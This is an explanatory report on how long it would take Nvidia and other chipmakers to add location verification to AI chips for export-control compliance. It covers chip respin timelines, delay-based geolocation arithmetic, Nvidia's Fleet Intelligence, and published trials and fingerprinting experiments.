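A factory takes about 12 weeks on average to finish a wafer, and 14 to 20 weeks with an advanced process, according to EMSNow, a news site for electronics manufacturers. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry. A chip made with an advanced process can therefore take 18 to 28 weeks in total. If a company taped out a design on January 1, the packaged chips would be ready between early May and mid-July. Factories can rush a small first batch, but the wafers still have to go through every step.

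Engineers then test the first manufactured chips. They can now run real software at full speed, which exposes faults that the much slower simulations missed. They work around some of these faults in firmware, and others need a respin.

Few chips are right the first time, so a company that plans on perfect first silicon is taking a large risk. Siemens EDA says only 5 percent of surveyed chip projects reported success with their first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, told Semiconductor Engineering that the historical rate had been around 30 percent (*First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). These figures cover many kinds of chips, and a respin, or revision of the chip, can change one mask or most of them.

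Each batch in volume production requires another pass through the factory. The factory also has to raise its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. EMSNow estimates that perfecting the process for a new chip takes around 24 weeks, some of which overlaps with other work.

Nvidia does not publish how long its design stages take, so the times for those stages in this table are rough estimates for a large AI chip.

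| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6–12 months | Estimate |
| Logic design | 9–15 months | Estimate |
| Verification | Alongside logic and physical design, until tape-out | About half of project time, according to Siemens EDA |
| Physical design | 6–12 months, beginning before logic design ends | Estimate |
| Fabrication | 14–20 weeks | EMSNow |
| Packaging and factory testing | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
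| Testing of first silicon | 2–6 months | Estimate |
| Respin, if the chip needs one | About 3 months for a small, urgent correction | Blackwell in 2024 |
| Raising yield and volume | Around 24 weeks, partly in parallel | EMSNow |

The stages overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of the rows. Tape-out comes roughly one and a half to two and a half years after the start, and the first chips ship about a year after that.

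### The Blackwell correction of 2024

The time a respin takes depends mostly on which layers change. A chip's transistors are at the bottom, with many layers of wiring above them. If only the wiring changes, the factory can use new masks to finish wafers it has paused partway through production. Designers also scatter spare transistors around a chip so that small repairs can be made by changing only the wiring. A change to the transistors needs a full pass through the factory.

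Nvidia had to correct Blackwell as it was preparing to sell the chip in volume. In May 2024 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said shipments would start in the company's second fiscal quarter and increase in the third, according to Quartz. In early August, reports appeared of a delay of three months or more because of technical problems, according to CRN's *Nvidia*.

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in written commentary on August 28, reprinted by The Next Platform (2024), that the company had sent Blackwell samples to customers in the second quarter and had since changed the chip's mask "to improve production yield". She said production would now ramp up in the fourth fiscal quarter, which ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025.

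The chip worked, but each wafer yielded too few good ones. Huang told analysts that "there were no functional changes necessary", Quartz reported, and customers already had working samples, according to Fierce Sensors. In October, Huang said that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had passed on rumors that the fix affected the top wiring layers and the contacts between the chip and its package. If so, Nvidia may have been able to finish wafers that were already partly made, which would help explain how quickly it recovered.

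By Nvidia's own dates, the correction delayed the production ramp by one quarter from the May plan. Fortune (2024) noted that the new schedule still fit Nvidia's earlier promise to begin shipments in the second half of the year, though only at the late end of that range.

Blackwell is close to a best case for a respin. Nvidia knew what it had to change, the change added no new function to test, and the company had reason to move quickly because it expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the first quarter of the ramp. Even a very small new security function would need a specification, some logic design and verification before manufacturing could start. If that work takes two to four months, manufacturing 18 to 28 weeks, and testing one to three months, the revised chip would be ready in roughly seven to thirteen months.

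That estimate applies only if the function can use circuits already on the chip or a few spare transistors. A respin can add a larger block if engineers redo the transistor layers and find space for it, but that is more like designing a new chip.

### Changing the board or the rack

A company can change the circuit board or server around the chip instead of the chip itself. This avoids the wait for a chip factory, and engineers can often build and test several versions of a board in the time it takes to make one wafer.

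Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secondary processor that sits next to an existing AI chip and reports its location. They also discuss a more ambitious secure processor that can supervise what the AI chip does and might sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That estimate excludes the time needed to install it in data centers around the world.

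Changes at this level are not always quick. At its conference in March 2026, Nvidia showed a new rack, Kyber, that connects 144 AI chips through a large circuit board called a midplane instead of cables. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that problems making the midplane had delayed the rack to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied this and said its plans had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

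The board is unusually hard to make. The manufacturer presses three 26-layer boards together to form its 78 layers, and it replaces more than 20,000 cables, according to 龙's article *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. SemiAnalysis put the delay at more than 12 months. A small card with a security processor would be far simpler, but Kyber's delay is a reason not to assume that every change outside the chip will take only a few months.

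### How Nvidia launches a chip every year

Since late 2023, Nvidia has planned to release new AI products every year. Each chip takes several years to develop, but Nvidia can keep this pace because different teams work on several generations at once.

In a March 2026 speech, Huang described NVIDIA's plan as "Every single year, brand new architecture," and the company was working on several generations at once. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), it was making racks of Blackwell chips in volume while customers tried early Rubin systems, one of which was already running at Microsoft. Rubin Ultra, the next chip, was "taping out", and engineers were also working on Feynman, the generation after that.

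| Nvidia generation | Public announcement | Tape-out | Shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Not public | Samples May–July 2024; production ramp November 2024–January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | June 2024 | Not public | Planned for the second half of 2025; in volume production by March 2026 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | By August 2025 | August–October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | Around March 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
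| Feynman | March 2025 | Not announced | Planned for 2028 |

Nvidia's Rubin platform is the most useful guide to how long a chip generation takes. Nvidia first named it in June 2024, The Next Platform reports. Huang told reporters in Taipei in August 2025 that Nvidia had taped out six new chips for the platform. In November 2026, Nvidia announced in its results for the quarter that ended on October 25 that Vera Rubin had shipped. At least two years therefore passed between the first public plan and the first shipments, and engineers had presumably started earlier. The first volume sales came about a year after tape-out.

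The later dates in the table are plans, and Nvidia sometimes changes its products during development. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had dropped a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute chips in one package because of packaging problems. SemiAnalysis said a version with two would remain. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said in November that the roadmap was on track.

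Feynman is the riskiest generation on the list. It will be Nvidia's first to stack pieces of GPU silicon on top of each other, and TSMC will make it with a new process, according to Jon Peddie Research. These changes give its designers good reason to refuse late additions.

In June 2024, AMD also committed to releasing a new AI chip each year, starting with the MI325X in late 2024, followed by the MI350 series in 2025 and the MI400 series in 2026. It later announced the MI500 series for 2027. If AMD tapes out about a year before launch, as Nvidia did with Rubin, it probably froze the MI500 design well before the end of 2026.

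Yearly launches shorten the wait for the next chip without shortening the time it takes to design each one. Suppose a company ships a new generation every 12 months and freezes each design F months before shipping it. If engineers need S months to specify a new block and write its logic, the block can go into the first design that freezes after that. The time from request to shipment is between S + F months, if the block is ready just before a freeze, and S + F + 12 months, if it just misses one.

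For a small block, six months is a plausible value for S. If the freeze comes nine months before tape-out and shipments begin a year after tape-out, F is 21 months. The feature would then reach customers 27 to 39 months after the request.

### A feature requested on the day the law is signed

If the president signed the defense bill on December 31, 2026, and Nvidia received a complete request for a new circuit the same day, Rubin would already be on sale and Rubin Ultra would be about nine months past tape-out. Nvidia would have to respin either chip to add the circuit.

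The new block would be ready a few months too late for Feynman. Nvidia has given only the year 2028 for Feynman's release, but if it follows Rubin's pattern and ships in October, its tape-out would be around October 2027 and its design freeze around January 2027. Engineers would need until about the end of June 2027 to get the block ready, so the earliest generation that could include it would be the one for 2029.

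| Approximate date | Step for the new block |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Nvidia receives the request |
| End of June 2027 | Engineers finish the specification and the first version of the logic |
| January 2028 | Design freeze for the 2029 generation |
| October 2028 | Tape-out |
| February–April 2029 | First packaged chips come back for testing |
| October 2029 | First shipments |

This schedule leaves little slack after tape-out. Wafers for volume production need another 18 to 28 weeks, so if both passes through the factory took 28 weeks, there would be no time for testing between them. Nvidia could start volume wafers before the tests ended and pause them before adding the wiring layers, in case it had to make a small correction. A fault in the transistor layers would probably delay shipments until the spring of 2030.

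The other routes are faster but can do less. A minor respin of Rubin or Rubin Ultra could be ready between August 2027 and February 2028, so it might or might not meet the one-year deadline in the June amendment. A separate security processor on the board might be ready to install by late 2028, if Scher and Thiergart are right that one version would take less than two years.

The most uncertain assumption is the date of Feynman's design freeze. If Nvidia kept the design open until three months before tape-out, the freeze would come in July 2027, leaving just enough time to add a small block that could ship in October 2028. Nvidia might also have started work on the feature before the law passed, or left room in the design for a security block it expected to need.

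The date could also be later. Nvidia has not announced a chip for 2029. According to The Next Platform, a "Feynman Ultra" is likely, and if that is the 2029 product and it reuses most of Feynman's silicon, the new block might have to wait until 2030. The timeline also assumes that Nvidia gets a complete specification on the first day, in which case the block would be ready at the end of June 2027, roughly six months before the January freeze. If officials took longer than those six months to decide what the circuit should do, the feature would miss the 2029 chip and slip by another year.

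## Can firmware make existing chips prove where they are?

If Nvidia began work on a new circuit at the end of 2026, customers would get it in late 2029. New firmware could reach chips already in data centers in about a year. It could probably show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but showing that the chip is in Malaysia rather than nearby Singapore would be much harder.

There is still little evidence that firmware can make existing chips prove where they are. Prototypes exist, but nobody has published measurements from a test in which a data-center AI chip answered a timed challenge with its own key.

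### How a delay limits the distance

Researchers usually call the bill's ping-based method delay-based location verification. O'Gara and colleagues describe an exchange that works like this:

1. The landmark server and the chip set up an encrypted connection over the internet.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its built-in key and sends back the result.
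4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a distance.

Since only the chip can sign the new challenge, the challenge has to travel all the way to the chip, and the reply has to travel all the way back. Neither can go faster than light, so the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be:

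**distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2**

The processing time is how long the chip spends signing, when no signal is moving. The server divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fiber, which carries nearly all long-distance internet traffic. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 100 km to the distance limit at fiber speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed.

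Using the speed of light in fiber gives a tighter limit than using its speed in a vacuum, which no link can exceed. The risk is that an operator could rent a microwave or satellite link, which carries signals at close to the vacuum speed, and get a reply back sooner than fiber would allow.

Replies take longer than either speed suggests, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a chip is usually well inside its distance limit. O'Gara and colleagues also cover methods that estimate the actual distance, for example from past measurements of how long replies normally take in each region. These are often more precise, but their estimates can be too short or too long. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could make a chip seem to be somewhere else by using dark fiber, a private optical line that avoids the detours of the public internet. This could fool an estimate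 based on normal internet delays, but not a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

Mulligan points out that attackers can fake GPS signals, and that the signals often do not get through the walls of a data center.

### A 12-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark server in Singapore sends it a challenge and receives a valid reply 12 milliseconds later. The nearest undisputed Chinese territory is the south coast of the island of Hainan, about 1,970 km from Singapore. (China also controls some disputed reefs in the South China Sea that are closer, but they are unlikely places for an AI data center.)

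At fiber speed, the chip can be at most 200 × 12 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km away. At vacuum speed, the limit is 1,800 km. Hainan is outside both circles, so the chip is not in China. The table shows how the answer changes with other reply times.

| Round-trip time | Known processing time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does the reply rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ms | 0 | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
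| 12 ms | 2 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 16 ms | 0 | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only if no link is faster than fiber |
| 25 ms | 0 | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

The 12-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore. That area includes all of peninsular Malaysia, Jakarta, southern Thailand and Ho Chi Minh City. It also includes the southern tip of Myanmar, about 1,120 km away. Myanmar is also a destination of concern because of a long-standing US arms embargo.

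A second landmark can settle that point. If the same chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 km of that city at fiber speed and 600 km at vacuum speed. Either limit rules out Myanmar, which is more than 800 km away. The chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore, Sumatra or the far south of Thailand. Telling Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru would be harder still, because their centers are about 20 km apart and a round trip in fiber takes only a fifth of a millisecond.

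The June amendment would not require that much precision. It asks only about destinations of concern, and two quick replies would rule those out.

An operator in Shanghai could send the chip's traffic through a computer in Malaysia so that the chip appears to have a Malaysian internet address. That would fool a website that guesses locations from addresses. But the challenge would still have to reach the key in Shanghai, about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

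A late reply does not show that a chip is in China, since a chip elsewhere can also reply late if the network is congested or the server is too far away. An operator can also slow down a reply on purpose. Mulligan notes that this would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. The June amendment's rule on reporting failed checks would allow something close to this.

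Honest operators near a border would have the most trouble. Hanoi is about 130 km from China. To rule out China on its own, a server there would have to receive the reply within 1.3 milliseconds at fiber speed, or 0.9 at vacuum speed. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, makes the same calculation for a site 385 km from China's border, with North Korea in between, and gets limits of 3.85 milliseconds in fiber and 2.56 in a vacuum. The real limits there would be stricter, because North Korea is closer and is also under an embargo.

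### The trouble with slow signatures

The server has to allow for the time a chip spends signing, which it cannot measure directly. If a chip takes between 5 and 15 milliseconds, depending on what else its security controller is doing, the server can safely subtract only 5 milliseconds from the response time.

If the server subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing but the chip took 15, the server counts the other 10 as travel time. In the Singapore example, that would raise the fiber limit from 1,200 km to 2,200 km, and the check would no longer rule out Hainan. Subtracting the average of 10 milliseconds would be worse, because whenever the chip signed in 5, the fiber limit would be 500 km too short and the server might clear a chip that was in China.

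There seems to be no public figure for how long Nvidia's chips take to sign one short challenge. *Confidential compute attestation guide*, from the cloud company io.net, puts the first run of a full attestation check at 45 to 60 seconds. That includes downloading reference files, so it reveals little about how long the signature takes. Still, the standard check seems useless for locating a chip by timing its reply. A reply that took 45 seconds would show only that the chip was within 4.5 million km, so it could be anywhere on Earth.

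One solution is to take the signature out of the timed part. Cryptographers call this kind of protocol distance bounding, and a simple version has four steps:

1. The chip picks a secret random number and sends the server a sealed commitment to it, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The server sends its challenge and starts the clock.
3. The chip combines the two numbers with a very simple operation, which takes almost no time, and replies. The server stops the clock.
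4. The chip signs a record of the whole exchange and sends it. This step can take as long as it needs.

A computer near the landmark cannot give the quick reply, because it does not have the chip's secret number. The signature at the end shows that the chip with the right key took part.

This works only if the secret number stays inside the chip. An AI chip usually has no internet connection of its own, so its messages pass through the server's ordinary processor, which the operator controls. If the software on that processor handled the quick reply, the operator could copy the secret number to a computer in Singapore and leave the chip in Shanghai. The chip's protected firmware should therefore handle the quick reply.

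Repeating the test reduces the effect of the other delays. Congestion and busy processors can only make a reply slower, so the server can send a hundred challenges and use the fastest reply. The chipmaker can also measure the shortest possible processing time for each chip model, which the server can safely subtract from the reply time.

### What existing chips have, and what they lack

Existing chips have most of the parts needed to prove where they are. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows that device attestation works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and the newer B200 as chips that its attestation service can check.

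| Part | On Nvidia chips in use today | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Built into the chip | Possibly a separate key for location checks, in secure storage |
| Device attestation | Works on Hopper and Blackwell | A short version that is fast enough to time |
| Firmware | Nvidia can update it | New code and tests for each chip family |
| Route to the internet | Through the server's processor | Software to pass on challenges, and permission through the data center's firewall |
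| Landmark servers | Nvidia has some for its own software | More of them near high-risk places |

Avellar and Grunewald describe the new firmware as a limited interface that would let the chip answer landmark servers without giving them any other access. The chip would also need new or updated software to handle the messages. They put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million, and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, citing a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne. Mulligan cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. With 500 servers, the network would cost $5,000 to $25,000 per server each year. Nvidia could easily afford this, though who would run the servers is a separate question.

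The code may be short, but testing it would take longer than its length suggests, because the same chip goes into boards and servers from many companies and a faulty update could put thousands of expensive chips out of service. Operators would also have to schedule the update, since installing new firmware usually means restarting the chip. Large data centers tend to plan such work weeks ahead.

Some secure data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection, so their chips could not take part in location checks. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. These sites would have to use audits or company attestations, which the bill accepts.

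If a million chips each answered one challenge a day, the whole network would handle only about 12 challenges a second. But if network faults made one check in a thousand fail, someone would have to investigate 1,000 failures a day. The system would need to retry failed checks automatically before it reported anyone.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has gone further in public than anyone else, with its Fleet Intelligence software. A customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. In a December 2025 post, Nvidia said the program could read information but could not change how a chip works, and that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

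The company's post did not explain how the service would find a chip's location, but a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today did, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software would measure the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and use the chips' confidential-computing features, which include device attestation. An Nvidia official said the result would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That is a loose standard, because such services sometimes identify the correct city but can also get the country wrong.

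Nvidia released the service in May 2026. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or fail, according to Nvidia's launch post. The post gives no figure for location accuracy. It says customers can view their chips by "compute zones", which are groups of servers enrolled at the same site. This could mean that the customer tells the software where the servers are.

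The daily check shows that a chip is genuine and that its firmware is unaltered, but not where the chip is. The location is trustworthy only if the chip itself produces the timed reply, and Nvidia has not published enough detail to show whether it does. If the agent measures the delay on the server's ordinary processor, an operator could run the agent in Malaysia and forward the signing requests to a chip in China.

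Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but it offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore does not yet use the H100's ability to sign a statement about itself. TechInformed reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to start the location feature on Blackwell because that generation has stronger attestation and security than older ones, and that it was looking at options for the older chips.

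Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data-center chips by November 30, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Coverage should rise under the new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after shipment, which suggests the company does not regard the software as enough by itself.

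Buyers may have their own reasons to install the tool. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt it if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

### What the published trials measured

Alpay and Alpay (2026) describe the most detailed public test on data-center chips in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented several Nvidia chips over the internet and, without using the chips' keys, checked whether the machines were where the provider said they were. They timed signals between each machine and landmarks in known places, then converted the times into distance limits using a signal speed of two-thirds the speed of light.

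Their early attempt, on a machine in Bulgaria, was not very precise. Thirty landmarks returned usable times, but the tightest limit these put on the machine's distance from a landmark was 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay also tested 11 false locations around the world. The measurements ruled out nine, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

They got much better results with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices:

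| Chip | Landmarks used | Distance from the claimed site | Tightest single limit | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | 168 | Within 44 km | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 (2017) | 167 | Within 270 km | 298 km | 11 of 11 |

The difference came mainly from how close the nearest landmark was. One device near the B200 received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, while the V100 had no landmark so near. A 169th device in the B200 test reported a reply too fast to be possible from its listed position, probably because the position was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. A real scheme would need more reliable information about where its landmarks were.

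These results show that ordinary internet timing can locate a data center in much of Southeast Asia precisely enough to rule out China, if there are landmarks nearby. They show less about the chips, because in the B200 test the timed signals went to an open network port on the rented machine and the AI chip responded to none of them. There was no signing delay to make the result less precise, and a dishonest provider could have responded from a different machine.

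Alpay and Alpay recorded a fingerprint of a chip to connect it to the machine. Reading from memory takes slightly different times in different parts of a chip, and this pattern varies from one chip to the next. On one chip, the pattern stayed almost the same through six hours of heavy use. Their comparison test told two chips apart every time, but the chips were different products, which made the task easier. In small tests of a similar idea, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. A fingerprint could be useful if someone extracted a chip's key, but it takes time to measure, so it cannot simply replace the signature in a timed reply.

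Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of the method worked on the H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, also mentions working H100 prototypes and says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Neither source gives the number of chips, the distances or the errors.

Fifty miles is about 80 km, and a signal in fiber covers that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds. The B200 result was almost exactly 0.8 milliseconds, so the claim is plausible for a well-connected site with a landmark close by. If the chip itself has to reply, the server would also need a figure for the processing time that is accurate to within a fraction of a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues still list accuracy around countries under export controls as an open question.

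### One year, or two to four?

The two published estimates of how long this would take seem far apart. Avellar and Grunewald list delay-based verification among the methods that could be in place in about one year. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible, but they expect it to take two to four years and to have relatively low precision.

| | Avellar and Grunewald | Scher and Thiergart |
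|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About one year | Two to four years |
| When they wrote it | August 2026, republished in September | November 2024, republished in June 2025 |
| Date it implies | Around August 2027 | November 2026 to November 2028 |
| Main opponent | Smugglers and companies that evade export controls | Governments with large resources |
| Hardware | Existing chips with new firmware | New chips, or an extra processor beside existing ones |

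Different starting dates explain much of the gap. August 2027 falls inside Scher and Thiergart's range. Nvidia also did considerable work between the two reports and had been demonstrating its software privately for some months before December 2025.

The rest of the gap comes from what each pair wanted the system to withstand. Scher and Thiergart considered a treaty between countries such as the United States and China, in which a government might try to extract a chip's key and use it somewhere else. They think preventing this would probably require better physical security than chips have now. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive and easier to notice, and a method can do that even if a determined government could defeat it. Their standard is more relevant to the Chip Security Act.

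Their estimate is also less exact than it looks, because one year was the cutoff for including a method in their paper, and they published no schedule for the firmware. No chipmaker has published one either, although, according to Newsroom America, Rep. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the bill's safeguards were feasible.

A team that already knows the chip might need one or two months to settle the protocol, two to four to write the code and try it on one model, and two or three for a security review and tests on different servers. Operators might then take three to six months to install it, for a total of roughly eight to fifteen months. Blackwell would probably take closer to eight, because Nvidia has already built much of the surrounding software. Hopper would take longer, and AMD would have to write and test its own firmware.

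Nvidia's record fits this range. Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025, and Nvidia announced its software seven months later and released it to customers a year after the bill. Nvidia has not said when it began the work, which may have taken more than a year. The software is also optional, and firmware that has to work against an unwilling operator would need more testing.

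## What would still need new silicon, and when could it ship?

More testing can remove mistakes from firmware, but it cannot protect a chip's secret key from someone with a well-equipped laboratory. That protection has to be built into the silicon or the package around it, and Nvidia cannot change either after the sale.

Existing chips have a good deal of security hardware because customers wanted to protect their data. Nvidia's Hopper generation introduced confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. Blackwell and Rubin also have it, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. A hospital that rents a chip to analyze patient records needs to know that the chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware, and a location check also depends on knowing both.

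| What a location check needs | What Nvidia's chips have now | What new silicon could add |
|---|---|---|
| A key that stays secret | A key in fuses, out of reach of software | Better protection against laboratory attacks |
| No return to old firmware | Some rollback protection, of unclear strength against the chip's owner | A separate version counter that can only go up |
| Code that nobody can skip at start-up | A check that Nvidia signed the firmware | A location check in the chip's permanent start-up code |
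| Fast signing | Signing, with no public figure for its speed | A circuit that always replies in the same short time |
| Detection of physical tampering | Protection against basic attacks only | Sensors, and a power source for them |

Less is publicly known about AMD's chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) says only that they probably have some kind of security processor that could support location verification.

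### The secret key

Nvidia burns the key into fuses, tiny elements on the chip that the factory can set only once. The chip never exposes the key to software, firmware or the server, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied the H100 from the outside and also concluded, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, that access is restricted, with only one of the chip's security controllers able to read the key.

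Nvidia keeps most of the design secret, so the researchers pieced this together from patents, a conference talk and the messages between the chip and its drivers. The talk and the patents give different accounts of which controller handles attestation. The evidence that software cannot reach the key is therefore reasonable, but it rests largely on Nvidia's own descriptions.

Physical attacks are a bigger worry. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that confidential computing protects against "basic" physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the connection between the chip and the server, but lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern chip's package is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon.

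That is probably enough protection against most smugglers. Every chip has its own key, so someone with 1,000 diverted chips would have to attack each one separately and would destroy some very expensive hardware. A government might accept those losses. New silicon could make the attack harder still, for example by having the chip rebuild its key from tiny manufacturing differences each time it starts, instead of storing it.

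### Old firmware and skipped checks

Every time an Nvidia chip starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, and the hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next restart. An operator therefore cannot run their own version that leaves out the location check. But older versions without a location check would also pass the signature check, because Nvidia signed those too.

With rollback protection, the chip keeps a record of the oldest version it will accept. That record has to be in hardware that can only count upward, such as a row of fuses, or the chip's owner could reset it. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's design covers. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of these security features on Hopper servers that once they have firmware 1.8.0 or later, a rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This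 could mean only that Nvidia will not help if something breaks, or it could mean that the chip refuses the old version, which it would have to do to stop a determined owner.

A location check can work even if rollback protection is weak. The chip's signed statement identifies the firmware it is running, so a landmark server can reject a chip with an outdated version. Under the June amendment, Commerce could make companies report that rejection as a failed check. Rollback protection would matter more for the operating licenses that Rep. Foster has proposed, because old firmware might let a chip run without a license.

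Start-up code raises a similar issue. On the H100, a small controller starts first, and the driver on the server then sends it more firmware. Gu and colleagues found that the controller runs this firmware only if it has a valid Nvidia signature. The signature shows who wrote the code but does not guarantee that the code includes a location check. Nvidia could put the check into all new firmware and make new drivers depend on it. For a stronger guarantee, Nvidia would have to put the check into the code that the factory builds permanently into the chip.

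It is not clear that building the location check into silicon would be worth the trouble. A chip that refused to start without a location check would have something close to a kill switch, which the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require. A chip that ran the check and kept working regardless of the result would be acceptable, but without a network connection the check would fail, just as it does in firmware.

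### Faster replies

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so the company has had little reason to make it fast or consistent in timing. A signature that takes anywhere from 5 to 15 milliseconds can add as much as 1,000 km of uncertainty to the chip's distance limit. New silicon could include a dedicated circuit that answers challenges quickly and consistently. If its response time were known to within a microsecond, the chip would add only about 100 meters of uncertainty.

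The network would then be the main source of error. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark about 400 km away in Osaka. The average one-way trip between data centers in the two cities takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the distance limit at fiber speed is 933 km. A faster chip would not reduce the extra 530 km or so. Brass and Aarne also applied the stricter limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, to real network times and thought it might fail to clear compliant chips more than half the time.

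More landmarks would help with this, and Nvidia or the government could add them without waiting for a new chip. Firmware can also keep the slow signature out of the timed part of the exchange. Faster silicon is therefore useful mainly for distinguishing between nearby places, such as Singapore and Johor Bahru, which the June amendment does not require.

Another possible improvement is a better path to the chip. Nvidia's talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, covered "out-of-band" attestation. This usually means going through the server's management controller instead of the main processor. The controller is a small separate computer with its own network connection. The operator still controls that connection, but the path passes through less other software.

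### Physical tampering

Tamper detection is the feature that most clearly needs new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering as an open challenge, especially against attackers with the resources of a state. They discuss components such as counters that only go up, secure clocks, tamper-proofing and a secure power source.

A chip has no power while it is being shipped, so an ordinary sensor would miss anything that happened to it between the factory and the data center. Designers would have to add a battery or a seal that changes permanently when broken, and firmware can provide neither. These parts could go in the chip's package or in an enclosure around the board, so the main silicon would not have to change.

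Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready, and they suggest security cameras to make sure counted chips stay in their data center. An inspector could also look for broken seals. Electronic detection would mostly help between visits.

### Can a fingerprint replace the key?

In May 2026, Tee and Happel tested a way to identify a chip even if someone has extracted its key. Their program makes the many processing units on an AI chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on small manufacturing differences, so the program records that order over many rounds and uses it as the chip's fingerprint.

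A fixed fingerprint would be easy to copy and resend. Tee and Happel therefore start each run with a number called a seed, which sets the parts of each processing unit that participate and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and a server would later request the fingerprint for a seed it had not used before.

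They rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight of the ten runs served as the recorded fingerprints and two as the test. The program then looked for the closest match among all 24 chips.

| Test | Correct chip identified | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8 percent | 97.3 to 99.5 percent |
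| Better match of two runs | 100 percent | 98.5 to 100 percent |

In a separate test of eight chips with 16 seeds, the fingerprints from different seeds were clearly different.

This is a promising result for such a simple program, and it needed no new silicon. But 24 chips is a small sample. The interval for the better test still allows an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 15,000 mistakes a day if a million chips each ran the test daily. The same chip also occasionally gave quite different results between runs. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change in temperature, all of which a chip goes through on its way to a customer.

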